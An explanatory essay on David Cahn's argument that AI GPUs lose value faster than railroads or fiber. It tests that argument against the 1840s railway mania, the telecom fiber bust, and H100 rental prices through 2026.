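# Fast-depreciating GPUs versus durable railroads and fiber: David Cahn's argument and its record

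## What David Cahn argued about GPUs and railroads

Companies train and run AI models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of them. The chips sit in data centers, buildings with their own power and cooling equipment. Spending on long-lived assets such as these chips and buildings is called capital expenditure, or capex. Most AI capex comes from hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. A smaller share comes from neoclouds, newer companies like CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs.

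All of these assets depreciate, but arguments about AI spending tend to conflate two meanings of the word. In a company's accounts, depreciation spreads an asset's cost over a chosen number of years, called its accounting life. In the market, depreciation means loss of value, and an asset's economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run. A GPU's accounting life and economic life can end years apart.

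People who defend AI spending often compare it to the railroad building of the 19th century, arguing that even if investors build too much too early, the track will still be there when traffic grows. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, responded to that comparison in June 2024. He had joined Sequoia the year before, aged 27, after five years at the investment firm Coatue, according to Axios' *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023). His response takes up only a few paragraphs of an essay on whether AI products could earn enough to pay for AI capex, and it relies on a calculation he had first made nine months earlier.

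### The revenue requirement

Cahn, in *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, started from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia was on course to sell GPUs at a run rate of $50 billion a year (a run rate is a recent period's sales scaled up to twelve months). For every dollar spent on a GPU, Cahn assumed, its owner spends about another dollar running it in a data center, which brings the cost to $100 billion. The business that uses the GPU to make a product has to earn something too. At a 50% margin, half of its sales go on computing, so sales must come to twice the cost, or $200 billion. With N for Nvidia's run-rate revenue, the revenue requirement is

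R = N × 2 × 2 = 4N

and it stands for the sales to end customers that one year's purchases of GPUs must bring in over their whole working life.

Cahn then credited Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple with $10 billion each in annual AI revenue and six other companies with $5 billion each, and added OpenAI's $1 billion. He called these "dummy assumptions" and thought them extremely generous, but the total still fell at least $125 billion short of the revenue needed.

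Later versions repeat the multiplication with new inputs. Cahn's June 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, *AI's $600B Question*, which contains the railroad passage, tripled the requirement and put the hole at $500 billion. A year later, his *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, also for Sequoia, raised the requirement to $840 billion. The latest figure is in his *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026).

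| Date | Nvidia run-rate revenue | Lifetime revenue requirement | Largest AI company revenue Cahn cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50B | $200B | OpenAI, $1B a year |
| June 2024 | $150B (implied) | $600B | OpenAI, $3.4B |
| June 2025 | $210B (forecast) | $840B | OpenAI, over $10B |
| July 2026 | $375B (implied) | $1.5T | Anthropic, a rumored $60B |

The four requirements add up to $3.14 trillion, which Cahn rounds to $3 trillion for the whole build-out since the launch of ChatGPT. He also reaches the $1.5 trillion another way, by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026. The match supports his first doubling, from chips to whole data centers, but it doesn't test the 50% margin, because both methods assume it.

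### How well the sum holds up

Cahn calls his $600 billion revenue requirement a lifetime figure but compares it with what companies earn in a single year. Readers can easily miss the difference. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, describes the $600 billion as annual revenue. The annual requirement depends on how long the chips keep earning. It is $200 billion if they last three years and $100 billion if they last six. Six years is the top of Morgan Stanley's assumed range for GPUs, compared with 15 years for the buildings that house them, according to the technology blog dshr (2026).

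This matters a good deal for the 2024 essay. A requirement of $600 billion and a hole of $500 billion imply that Cahn was granting the industry about $100 billion of annual AI revenue. With six-year chips, that would have covered the year's purchases with no hole at all. (The $100 billion was itself too kind. In June 2025 Cahn wrote that he had probably overestimated what the big technology companies were making from AI.)

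The comparison gets fairer the longer the spending goes on. Suppose the industry buys the same quantity of chips every year and each batch lasts six years. After six years, it has six batches running, each of which must earn a sixth of its required lifetime revenue per year, so the total needed per year is back at the full $600 billion. Cahn's shortcut therefore works for an industry that has spent at a steady pace for as long as its chips last, but it overstates the annual revenue needed by one that has just begun, as AI had in 2024.

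By 2026 the industry's youth excuses less of a shortfall. Spread over six years, the four requirements in the table come to roughly $520 billion a year. If chips last only three years, the 2023 batch no longer counts, and the requirements for the other three total $980 billion a year. Both figures are somewhat high because they treat the 2026 chips as already in use. Even so, the combined revenue of the two leading AI companies was far below either figure in mid-2026. Evans (2026) put Anthropic's run-rate revenue above $47 billion and OpenAI's at apparently more than $30 billion, and warned that Anthropic counts its sales before paying partners while OpenAI counts them after.

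Cahn's doubling is crude but does not seem far off, since a different calculation gives a similar result. The venture investor Tom Tunguz started with $431 billion of AI capex, assumed a five-year payback, 5% borrowing costs and a 60% gross margin, and calculated that the owners need $180 billion of revenue a year. Cahn's method would double the $431 billion and spread it over five years, which gives $172 billion a year.

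The multiplier has stayed at four, but what it covers has changed. In 2023 the dollar that Cahn added to each dollar of GPUs was for energy alone. In 2024 it covered energy, buildings, backup generators and other items, and Cahn acknowledged in a footnote that he had earlier "summarized" the non-GPU costs as energy. He also noted there that Nvidia had arrived at the same 50% share in a presentation to analysts in October 2023. By 2026 the first doubling converted GPU spending into total data center capex, which excludes electricity bills. The 2023 calculation included no profit for the cloud company between Nvidia and the end user, though Cahn said that adding one would raise the total. In the 2026 version a single 50% margin covers both the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product. The table therefore shows the growth in Nvidia's sales more reliably than the growth in what customers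 must pay. Cahn expects the GPU-based calculation to give too low a total from now on, because it misses chips that Nvidia does not make and because memory has become so expensive.

Cahn's energy assumption was among the first parts of his argument to be criticized. Guido Appenzeller invests in AI infrastructure at the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and was once chief technology officer of Intel's data platforms group, according to a16z's *Guido Appenzeller*. He replied to Cahn on Twitter in 2023, estimating that a dollar of hardware uses about 15 cents of electricity over five years, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*. On that estimate, the requirement for 2023 would have been $115 billion counting only energy and chips, a little over half of Cahn's figure. Appenzeller was right about electricity, and Cahn's factor of two holds only because buildings and equipment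 make up the rest.

Appenzeller's main objection was that AI would become part of every product that contains software, so $50 billion of GPUs should be compared with the $5 trillion that the world spends on information technology each year. He drew an analogy to networking equipment. Businesses spend more than $200 billion a year on it, but nobody looks for $800 billion of "networking software" revenue to justify that spending. Google, for example, uses networks to sell advertisements and earns its return as advertising revenue.

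This accounting point is sound, and it explains why a tally of AI products will always miss some of the return. It helps some GPU owners more than others, since Meta can earn back a chip through better-targeted advertising, while a neocloud earns only rent. The GPUs came to 1% of Appenzeller's $5 trillion in 2023, but hyperscaler capex of $750 billion would be 15% of that, which is much harder to absorb in the general budget.

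Cahn has changed his view of AI revenue but not of the spending. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), he wrote that nothing short of AGI, a machine with the general abilities of a person, could justify the investments then under discussion. In December 2025 he still put AI's revenue in the tens of billions a year. Seven months later he wrote that AI coding had opened a clearer path to earning back data center capex than had existed when he began, and that Anthropic's growth should leave everyone "in awe". *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), posted on November 30, still calls the level of capex unsustainable, while also saying that the fundamentals of AI have never been stronger.

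### The reply to the railroad comparison

In his June 2024 essay, Cahn presents the railroad comparison as one of the major rebuttals to his original calculation. According to this rebuttal, buying GPUs now is like laying track ahead of demand, because traffic will arrive later and so will places worth traveling to. Cahn writes, "I actually agree with this," then lists what he thinks the comparison leaves out.

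Cahn begins with pricing power. Whoever owns the tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge something like a monopoly price, because there is room for only so many lines between two cities. GPU computing is sold by the hour, an hour in one data center is a close substitute for an hour in another, and new companies kept entering the market in 2024. Cahn adds that when a business has high fixed costs and low marginal costs (the cost of serving one more customer), competition pushes prices down to marginal cost unless a few firms control the market. His example is airlines. Once a plane is due to fly, one more passenger costs the airline very little, so almost any fare is better than an empty seat. Rivals with empty seats cut their fares for the same reason, until fares cover the fuel but not the aircraft. The owner of an idle GPU has the same incentive, because the purchase price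 is already spent and any rent above the cost of power and upkeep is better than none.

The mechanism is real, but it requires spare capacity and many sellers. Cahn thought both were arriving, and reported that buyers could by then get GPUs with reasonable lead times. His essays differ on the number of sellers, however. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, which he published the same summer, describes the cloud business as a "ruthless oligopoly" of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If those three end up owning most of the GPUs, prices need not fall all the way to marginal cost under the rule in the June essay. The airline comparison fits neoclouds better than it fits hyperscalers.

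Cahn next discusses what he calls investment incineration, which he says happened with railroads too. He cites *The Engines That Move Markets*, a history of technology investing, for the lesson that many people lose a lot of money in speculative waves, and that losers (canals, in the case of railroads) are easier to spot in advance than winners. So even an investor who fully accepts the railroad comparison has no reason to be reassured by it. Cahn returned to the point in 2025 in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, which groups railroads with the telecom bubble as cycles in which overbuilding was so heavy that returns took a long time to arrive, if they came at all.

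Cahn's best-remembered argument is about depreciation. Data centers were buying Nvidia's H100 when the company announced a next-generation chip, the B100, with 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, or twice the work per dollar. A buyer who can get enough B100s has no reason to pay more than half the original price for an H100, and should pay even less if the H100 uses more electricity for the same work. Each new generation lowers the older chip's value again. Cahn concluded that the market was overestimating how well H100s bought in 2024 would hold their value "in 3-4 years". He argued that physical infrastructure avoids this problem because it does not follow a "Moore's Law" type curve. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Railroad track does not lose half its value in a decade, because newer track does not carry twice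 the freight for the same money.

The calculation assumes that buyers can get the new chip, but Cahn predicted another shortage once the B100 went on sale. In a shortage, customers waiting for new chips keep paying for old ones. His forecast of three to four years from June 2024 runs to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so GPU prices up to December 2026 can be evidence for or against it but can't settle it. By his own multiplier, the argument about chip generations also applies to only half the spending, because the other half goes on things that don't follow Moore's Law.

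Cahn's last point is that cheaper GPU computing hurts those who own the chips and helps those who rent them. If his forecast came true, he wrote, it would "cause harm primarily to investors", while founders would gain from low prices and from what everyone had learned in the meantime. He had said much the same in 2023, when he expected AI to repeat a historical pattern in which overbuilding destroys capital and makes new products cheaper to develop. Defenders of the railroad comparison make a similar argument. The view is also convenient for his firm, Sequoia, which invests in AI startups. He wrote openly in the 2023 essay that Sequoia wanted to fund companies that would fill the revenue hole.

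### What the later essays add, and what Cahn did not claim

In the months after June 2024, Cahn extended the argument from chips to the data centers that house them. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, he argues that a company would build slowly if it had no competitors and were sure that AI would transform the world, because models and chip designs keep changing and data centers have to change with them. He asks what will happen to clusters of 25,000 and 50,000 GPUs once everyone has clusters of 100,000. He also repeats an industry remark that no one will ever train a leading model in the same data center twice. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* gives a physical reason: the next models called for about 300,000 GPUs, and a cluster of that size needs an entirely new data center. Meanwhile, hyperscalers were signing leases of 15 or 20 years.

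An old building that is too small for the next leading model can still run existing models for customers or train smaller ones. Cahn describes an asset losing its highest-paying use, which can ruin the investment even if the asset remains usable.

Cahn also thought that "overbuilding may be perfectly rational" for the companies doing it. Each time Microsoft spends more, Amazon has a reason to follow, because a company that waits may find that its rivals have taken the land, power and generators. Only firms that can survive large write-offs can stay in this race, which protects them from competition. But moving fast exposes them to depreciation. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, Cahn observes that a hyperscaler could build the shell of a data center and wait for demand before buying chips. If it stockpiles GPUs early, it pays for the chips and then takes a further loss as their value falls.

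Cahn thought the public would benefit from investment in AI data centers. In *AI is Now Shovel Ready*, he forecast cheaper computing for startups, new energy projects and construction jobs, but admitted that nobody knew whether demand would fill the new data centers. He ended *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* by calling the investments necessary to AI's long-term impact "whether or not" they turn a profit before they depreciate.

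Cahn's June 2024 essay does not claim that an AI bust would leave nothing behind, though people sometimes attribute that claim to him. Nor does it mention dark fiber, the optical cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s and left unused. Those contrasts come from other writers, who draw different conclusions from them. The investor Paul Kedrosky, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, wrote of data centers that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". Gavin Baker, another investor, argues against a bubble in a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI* by saying that "there are no dark GPUs", meaning that customers are using the chips as fast as companies install them. Cahn comes closest to Kedrosky in his 2025 essay on AGI, where he says depreciation makes the case for stockpiling computing power "tenuous at best", but that remark is about hoarding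 chips as a store of value.

In 2024 Cahn expected founders to come through a bust better off, but he has since become more pessimistic about this. In a post of November 30, 2026, he observes that most AI startups employ few people and spend almost all their money on GPUs, so they cannot cut staff and wait for better times as software companies did in 2022. He writes that when investors pull back, these companies will have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt.

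## What the railway and telecom busts left behind

The British railway mania of the 1840s and the telecom boom that collapsed after 2000 are good tests of Cahn's contrast between chips and physical infrastructure. In both, private investors paid for a large network well ahead of demand and lost much of their money, while the network stayed in use. How much the public gained from the overbuilding itself is less clear.

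### Railway investors and their losses

Private British railway companies needed Parliament's approval for each line before they could force landowners to sell. In 1843, when the country had about 2,000 miles of railway in service, Parliament approved 91 miles more. Over the next five years it approved nearly 9,800. The yearly figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010). The percentages are railway investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

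| Year | Miles approved | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0m | 1.0% | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1m | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0m | 5.2% | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9m | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1m | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1m | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |

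By 1852 the companies had opened about 5,300 miles, a little over half of what Parliament had approved. (Odlyzko's own figure of 60% includes the 2,000 miles that were running before the mania.)

Share prices peaked before railway companies had spent most of the money. They doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to *Railway Mania* (2011), a post on a financial history blog. The index Odlyzko uses then fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, a loss of 64%. Companies kept building through the decline because a finished line would earn at least a little, unlike an abandoned one.

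Odlyzko traces the losses to ordinary forecasting errors. The official projections for the new lines showed profits of only about 7% of capital. Construction then cost about 50% more than planned, working expenses took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue came in 30 to 40% short. Taking the middle of that last range, the return on capital works out at

7% × 0.65 × (0.5 ÷ 0.6) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.5%

He also calculates how much revenue the whole industry would have needed, much as Cahn does for AI. Railway revenue was about £6 million in 1845, and it would have had to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852 to meet investors' hopes. That would have been over a tenth of GDP and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

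Some railway managers committed fraud, most famously George Hudson, the "Railway King", but Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that fraud mainly hid the poor returns for a while. The major lines were still paying dividends, though smaller ones, in the early 1850s, after new investors' money had stopped coming in, which contradicts one critic's 1848 claim that dividends came entirely from that money. Nearly all bondholders, owners of preference shares and shareholders in lines that bigger companies took over did well. The losses fell on ordinary shareholders such as Charlotte Brontë, whose £50 shares in one of Hudson's lines rose to £120, then fell to £20 by late 1849.

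Cahn takes his point about investor losses from Alasdair Nairn's history of technology investing, *Engines That Move Markets*. Its publisher, Harriman House, summarizes the usual ending as "companies disappear, stocks collapse, and naive investors lose money". The British railway records support the claim about losses more than the claim about naivety. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors. They also found that railway insiders invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors. In *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) found that share prices correctly reflected the next changes in dividends but not the later ones. Odlyzko is more critical of investors, and thinks that by mid-1846 they could have worked out from public information, with ordinary arithmetic, that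 average returns had to disappoint.

An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was about half the size of the 1840s one and was profitable for investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents it as a counterexample to the idea that manias always fail. Its success helped persuade people to invest in the 1840s mania. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), a third mania in the 1860s added about as much mileage as that of the 1840s and was another disaster for investors. Two of the three manias therefore failed, which fits Cahn's claim that speculative frenzies "often" burn capital.

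### Later use of the lines

The new railways carried traffic as soon as they opened, but too little of it. Revenue per mile did not regain its 1845 level until 1856, eleven years after share prices peaked. By then total revenue had more than tripled, and the network was about three and a half times as long.

Mania investors had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but Britain didn't have about 24,000 miles in service until the early 1920s. In 1845 the satirist William Aytoun mocked the mania with an imaginary railway through an empty Scottish valley. Readers identified the valley as Strathfillan, which had two railways by 1894. The investors who lost money in 1849 were not merely early, though, because they had paid for only a few thousand of the 24,000 miles and later investors paid for most of the network.

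Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. But the right comparison is unclear, since much of continental Europe got its railways through central planning. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told the economist Tim Harford that financing by bubble left Britain with "a very inefficiently designed rail network" that still causes problems (*Are bubbles good, actually?*, 2025). The historian Mark Casson estimated that an efficient network could have served Britain on the eve of the First World War with 25 to 35% less mileage and cost (reported in Odlyzko, *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, 2016). On that estimate, Britain paid a third to a half more than it needed to, though Casson had the benefit of hindsight.

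An expensive network can be worth more to the public than to its owners. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that US companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. An investment could therefore ruin its owners and still be worthwhile for society. But Nordhaus measured innovation in general, and a second railway between the same two towns adds much less value than the first.

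### The telecom boom and its false number

In the late 1990s, telecom companies built networks based on a mistaken belief about how fast internet traffic was growing. The trade magazine Laser Focus World traces the belief to a February 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom, which claimed that traffic was doubling every three months. The US Department of Commerce endorsed the claim in 1998, relying on a white paper that drew partly on WorldCom's own data. Odlyzko, who had worked at AT&T, thought traffic might have grown that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had roughly doubled each year since. Over four years, traffic that doubles every three months grows more than 65,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it doubles annually.

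Carriers made a second mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to their whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth, according to Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*. Private data lines took 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls took the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. If those rates held for four years, total demand would grow by a factor of

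(0.10 × 2⁴) + (0.45 × 1.4⁴) + (0.45 × 1.1⁴) ≈ 4

which matches his estimate of what happened between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001.

Over the same four years the length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold. That alone would have left supply and demand roughly in balance. But engineers also greatly improved wavelength multiplexing, which sends many colors of light down one glass fiber, each carrying its own stream of data. Odlyzko estimates that this raised the capacity of each fiber 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew fourfold. By late 2002 one fiber could carry 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second, or 800 gigabits per second in total. Average traffic on all the internet backbones in the United States was about 300 gigabits per second, less than half of what that one fiber could carry.

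Estimates of the fiber laid vary widely. The research firm KMI counted about 106 million miles (170 million kilometers) of fiber in the United States by the end of 2001, 23% of it in long-haul routes. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported nearly 40 million miles and about $90 billion of spending over five years, while NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* gave 90 million miles and $30 billion.

### How much of the fiber stayed dark

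A carrier "lights" a fiber by installing the lasers and electronics that send data through it. In June 2001, the Deseret News ran the headline *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, and Channel Futures (2001) put the unlit share at 80% that December. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers were using only 10% of the available channels on those fibers. Together, these figures imply that carriers were using 1% of potential capacity.

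These shares exaggerate the waste. Most of the cost of a cable route is digging and rights of way, so a carrier saves money by laying spare strands while the trench is open, and some cables held 432 strands. The spare strands were also not ready for sale, since lighting a fiber cost one to two times as much as laying it, according to the carrier Qwest (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Fiber manufacturers argued on these grounds that lit capacity was much closer to balance with demand. Yet the analyst Shing Yin estimated that traffic filled only 5 to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped, partly because the traffic was split among so many competing carriers.

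Prices fell accordingly. The phone company IDT said that the price of a ten-year contract for a line able to carry nearly 600 conversations had dropped 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. Light Reading reported that TeleGeography had found prices on long-haul routes fell by an average of 70% over two years. Heavily indebted carriers could not survive the drop. Global Crossing, 360networks, Winstar and the data center company Exodus were all in bankruptcy by 2002, and WorldCom followed that July. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, counts more than 60 telecom bankruptcies in all.

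The collapse hurt suppliers as well. Spending on telecom equipment fell 24% in 2001 after growing 17% a year since 1995, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002), and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Odlyzko found no crash in telecom services, where total revenue was still rising. Customers benefited from lower prices, and a business that needed a line like IDT's in 2001 paid $10 million less than it would have two years earlier.

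Surviving carriers gradually bought up the failed networks. Level 3 acquired Global Crossing in 2011, and Zayo acquired 360networks the same year. The cable took longer to fill than optimists had expected. In 2001 the research firm TeleChoice thought the dark fiber linking the largest US cities could run out as early as 2004, but carriers laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade. Installations recovered to 19 million miles in 2011, the most since 2000. Much of the older capacity was still unlit then, though nobody knew how much.

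Use that starts at 1% of potential capacity has to grow 100-fold to fill the network, which helps explain the wait. That takes almost seven years if demand doubles annually, and about 13 years at the 41% annual growth implied by Odlyzko's fourfold rise in four years. Meanwhile, better multiplexing kept increasing the network's potential capacity.

Carriers could also need new cable while old cable lay idle, because the two were in different places. The glut was worst on long-haul routes between big cities, while the connections from those routes to individual buildings were a bottleneck. An office without such a connection couldn't use the idle long-haul fiber.

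### Did owning the network bring pricing power?

Railway promoters backed more rival lines than Cahn's example of the tracks between two cities suggests. Harford quotes an *Edinburgh Review* complaint from the 1830s mania that "two, three or four rival lines" often started at the same time. The duplication in Casson's estimate suggests that many such lines went ahead.

Odlyzko finds that revenues at the older British railways seem to have stayed high and even climbed during the 1840s, while the new lines mostly earned £1,000 to £1,500 per mile instead of the promised £2,000. Profits at the good lines still plummeted, hurting shareholders, because their companies also built branches and bought or leased weaker railways on terms that assumed high profits. The revenue figures are consistent with Cahn's view that the best routes had some monopoly power, but they do not show how far competing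 lines cut each other's prices, because revenue per mile combines fares with traffic.

Fiber fits Cahn's description badly. Although it is long-lived, it had many owners and turned out to be as much of a commodity as he says GPU computing is. About 40 companies ran internet backbones in the United States, with many parallel links on the main routes between cities. Charles Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant in Washington who remembered each company "laying fiber next to what was put there last month" until the mayor stopped the digging. The owner of a half-empty cable has the same reason to cut prices as the airline with an empty seat in Cahn's example. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom can be explained only by changes in both regulation and technology.

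### How long rails and glass lasted

Railway engineers called the track, with its sleepers and ballast, the "permanent way", although Tring Local History's *The Train Now Departing* points out that its parts were far from permanent. In a discussion among engineers in London in the late 1860s, published as *The Manufacture and Wear of Rails*, T. E. Harrison reported that iron rails on 700 to 800 miles of the North Eastern Railway had lasted about fifteen and a half years on average. Rails around stations with a lot of shunting lasted two or three years.

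Steel rails lasted far longer than iron ones. The first steel rail went into service at Derby in 1857, according to *Steels for rails* (Solano-Alvarez and Bhadeshia, 2024). In 1862 the London and North Western Railway began testing the two at Camden Town by laying steel on one side of the track and ordinary iron on the other. By the time of the engineers' discussion, 315 iron rails had worn out opposite 50 steel ones. The railway had removed only two of the steel rails, one to show at a scientific meeting and one after an accident, and the other 48 were still in good condition.

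Steel was a large technical improvement that made the railways' existing iron rails inferior. It did much less damage to their owners than a new chip does in Cahn's account, because the change came once, years after the mania, and companies could switch to steel as the iron wore out. They could also reuse worn rails. Harrison's company moved them from the main line to quiet branches, where he expected them to last another twenty years. Rails were also only part of the investment. British lines cost so much largely because of expensive land, high building standards and the need to avoid level crossings with roads, and companies did not have to pay those costs again when the rails wore out.

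Optical fiber is a harder case for Cahn's claim that physical infrastructure escapes Moore's Law. Between 1997 and 2001, multiplexing raised the capacity of a fiber by a factor of 100, while a chip that followed Moore's Law would have improved by a factor of four. Most of this improvement worked on fiber already in the ground. A carrier could replace the equipment at each end and keep the cable, whereas a new GPU does not improve an old one. That kept the cable useful for decades, but it also let competing carriers suddenly offer many times the original capacity of every existing cable, which helped push prices down so far.

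Undersea fiber did not always outlast its electronics. Transoceanic cables need powered equipment along their length, which is much harder to reach than equipment in a building. TAT-8, the first fiber cable across the Atlantic, opened in 1988 and could carry 560 megabits per second in total. Its operators shut it down in 2002, when a single wavelength on the newest cables carried almost 18 times as much.

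## How GPU values have moved since 2023

Cahn's forecast concerns the H100's economic life, which usually matters more than its physical wear. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the failure rate of modern data center GPUs at roughly 9% a year, tracing the figure to Meta's Llama 3 report. At that rate, 57% of the chips would still work after six years, even without repairs or replacements. A cheaper way to do the same computing could stop them earning money well before then.

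### Why an old chip keeps running

Cahn's conclusion that the B100 should halve the H100's price depends on the new chip's price. If the B100 did 2.5 times the work but cost twice as much as the H100, instead of 25% more, the old chip could keep 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, of its price. By the same reasoning, an hour on the H100 does 40% of the work of an hour on the new chip, so a customer who can get either should pay 40% of the new chip's rent for the H100.

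The lower limit on a GPU's rent is the cost of its power, space and upkeep. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts of data center capacity with about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 21 cents an hour per chip. Space and cooling, at an assumed $200 per kilowatt per month, add 57 cents. The total of roughly 80 cents leaves out staff and repairs, but it is probably still too high for an H100, which uses much less power.

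One-year H100 contracts were cheapest in October 2025, at about $1.70 an hour. Even then, the owner kept around 90 cents of that after running costs. The rent could have halved again and the chip would still have been worth running, although an owner who had borrowed to buy it might have gone bankrupt.

When customers can't get new chips, the 40% limit no longer holds. They bid against each other for old ones, and the rent depends on how much the computing is worth to them.

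### The dispute over accounting lives

Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, argued in 2025 that big technology companies were spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which summarizes a Yahoo Finance report. Burry's hedge fund had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors agreed.

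Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips. If it depreciates them evenly over six years, it records an expense of $10 billion a year, compared with $20 billion a year over three. The longer schedule raises reported profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three. The company spends the same cash either way, but investors who value it on its early profits may pay too much for it.

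Most hyperscalers had lengthened their depreciation schedules for servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, Alphabet did the same in 2023, and Meta went to five and a half years in January 2025. That same month, Amazon cut the schedule for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that the company's multi-year contracts outlast the depreciation period of its GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in August 2026. The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers for the chips before it has repaid the debt.

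Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued more broadly that older chips keep their value. He called Nvidia's computing hardware a durable, productive asset in high rental demand, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says Five-Year-Old GPUs Are Aging Like ‘Fine Wine,’ As Prices Climb* reports that he compared older GPUs to wine. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, because customers will pay more for a new chip if they expect it to hold its value.

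The H100 began shipping in 2022, and in late 2026 its rent was still several times its running cost, so a three-year economic life was too short for it. But a long economic life does not by itself justify six-year straight-line depreciation, which writes off the same amount every year. If a chip's rent falls steadily to zero over six years, the chip has earned three quarters of its total rent by the halfway point, yet the accounts still carry it at half its cost. So Burry could be right that companies record too little depreciation early on, even if he is wrong about how long chips last.

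### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

The longest published record comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells GPU price data and arranges some rentals. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives two price series for the H100. One is a composite that averages prices across the market, with extra weight on hyperscalers. The other comes from a survey of one-year contracts and includes the range covering the middle half of prices.

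| Period | Composite, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | n/a | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
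| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | n/a | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

How far GPU values have moved depends on the price series. The composite fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while the one-year price fell 44% from its early-2023 level. The one-year price then rose 38% in five months, while the composite barely moved. One likely reason is that the composite relies partly on posted on-demand prices, which providers seldom change. SemiAnalysis considers the share of on-demand capacity in use a better guide to demand than its price, and on-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026. Most rentals by value are under contract, so the one-year series is the better measure of what owners earn.

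On that series, Cahn's argument looked strong for more than a year. In October 2025 the midpoint was about $1.70, only 17 cents above half the early 2023 price. But by April 2026, a one-year contract cost slightly more than it had when he published his essay in June 2024.

Rents stayed high through the autumn, though the indexes differ on how high. The data company Silicon Data has tracked the H100 since September 2024. Its index averaged $2.36 in June 2025, according to AI CERTs, and stood near $3.11 in November 2026, still below its starting level. Sing Tao Daily reports that the November 2026 price was almost 60% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $1.95 in November 2025.

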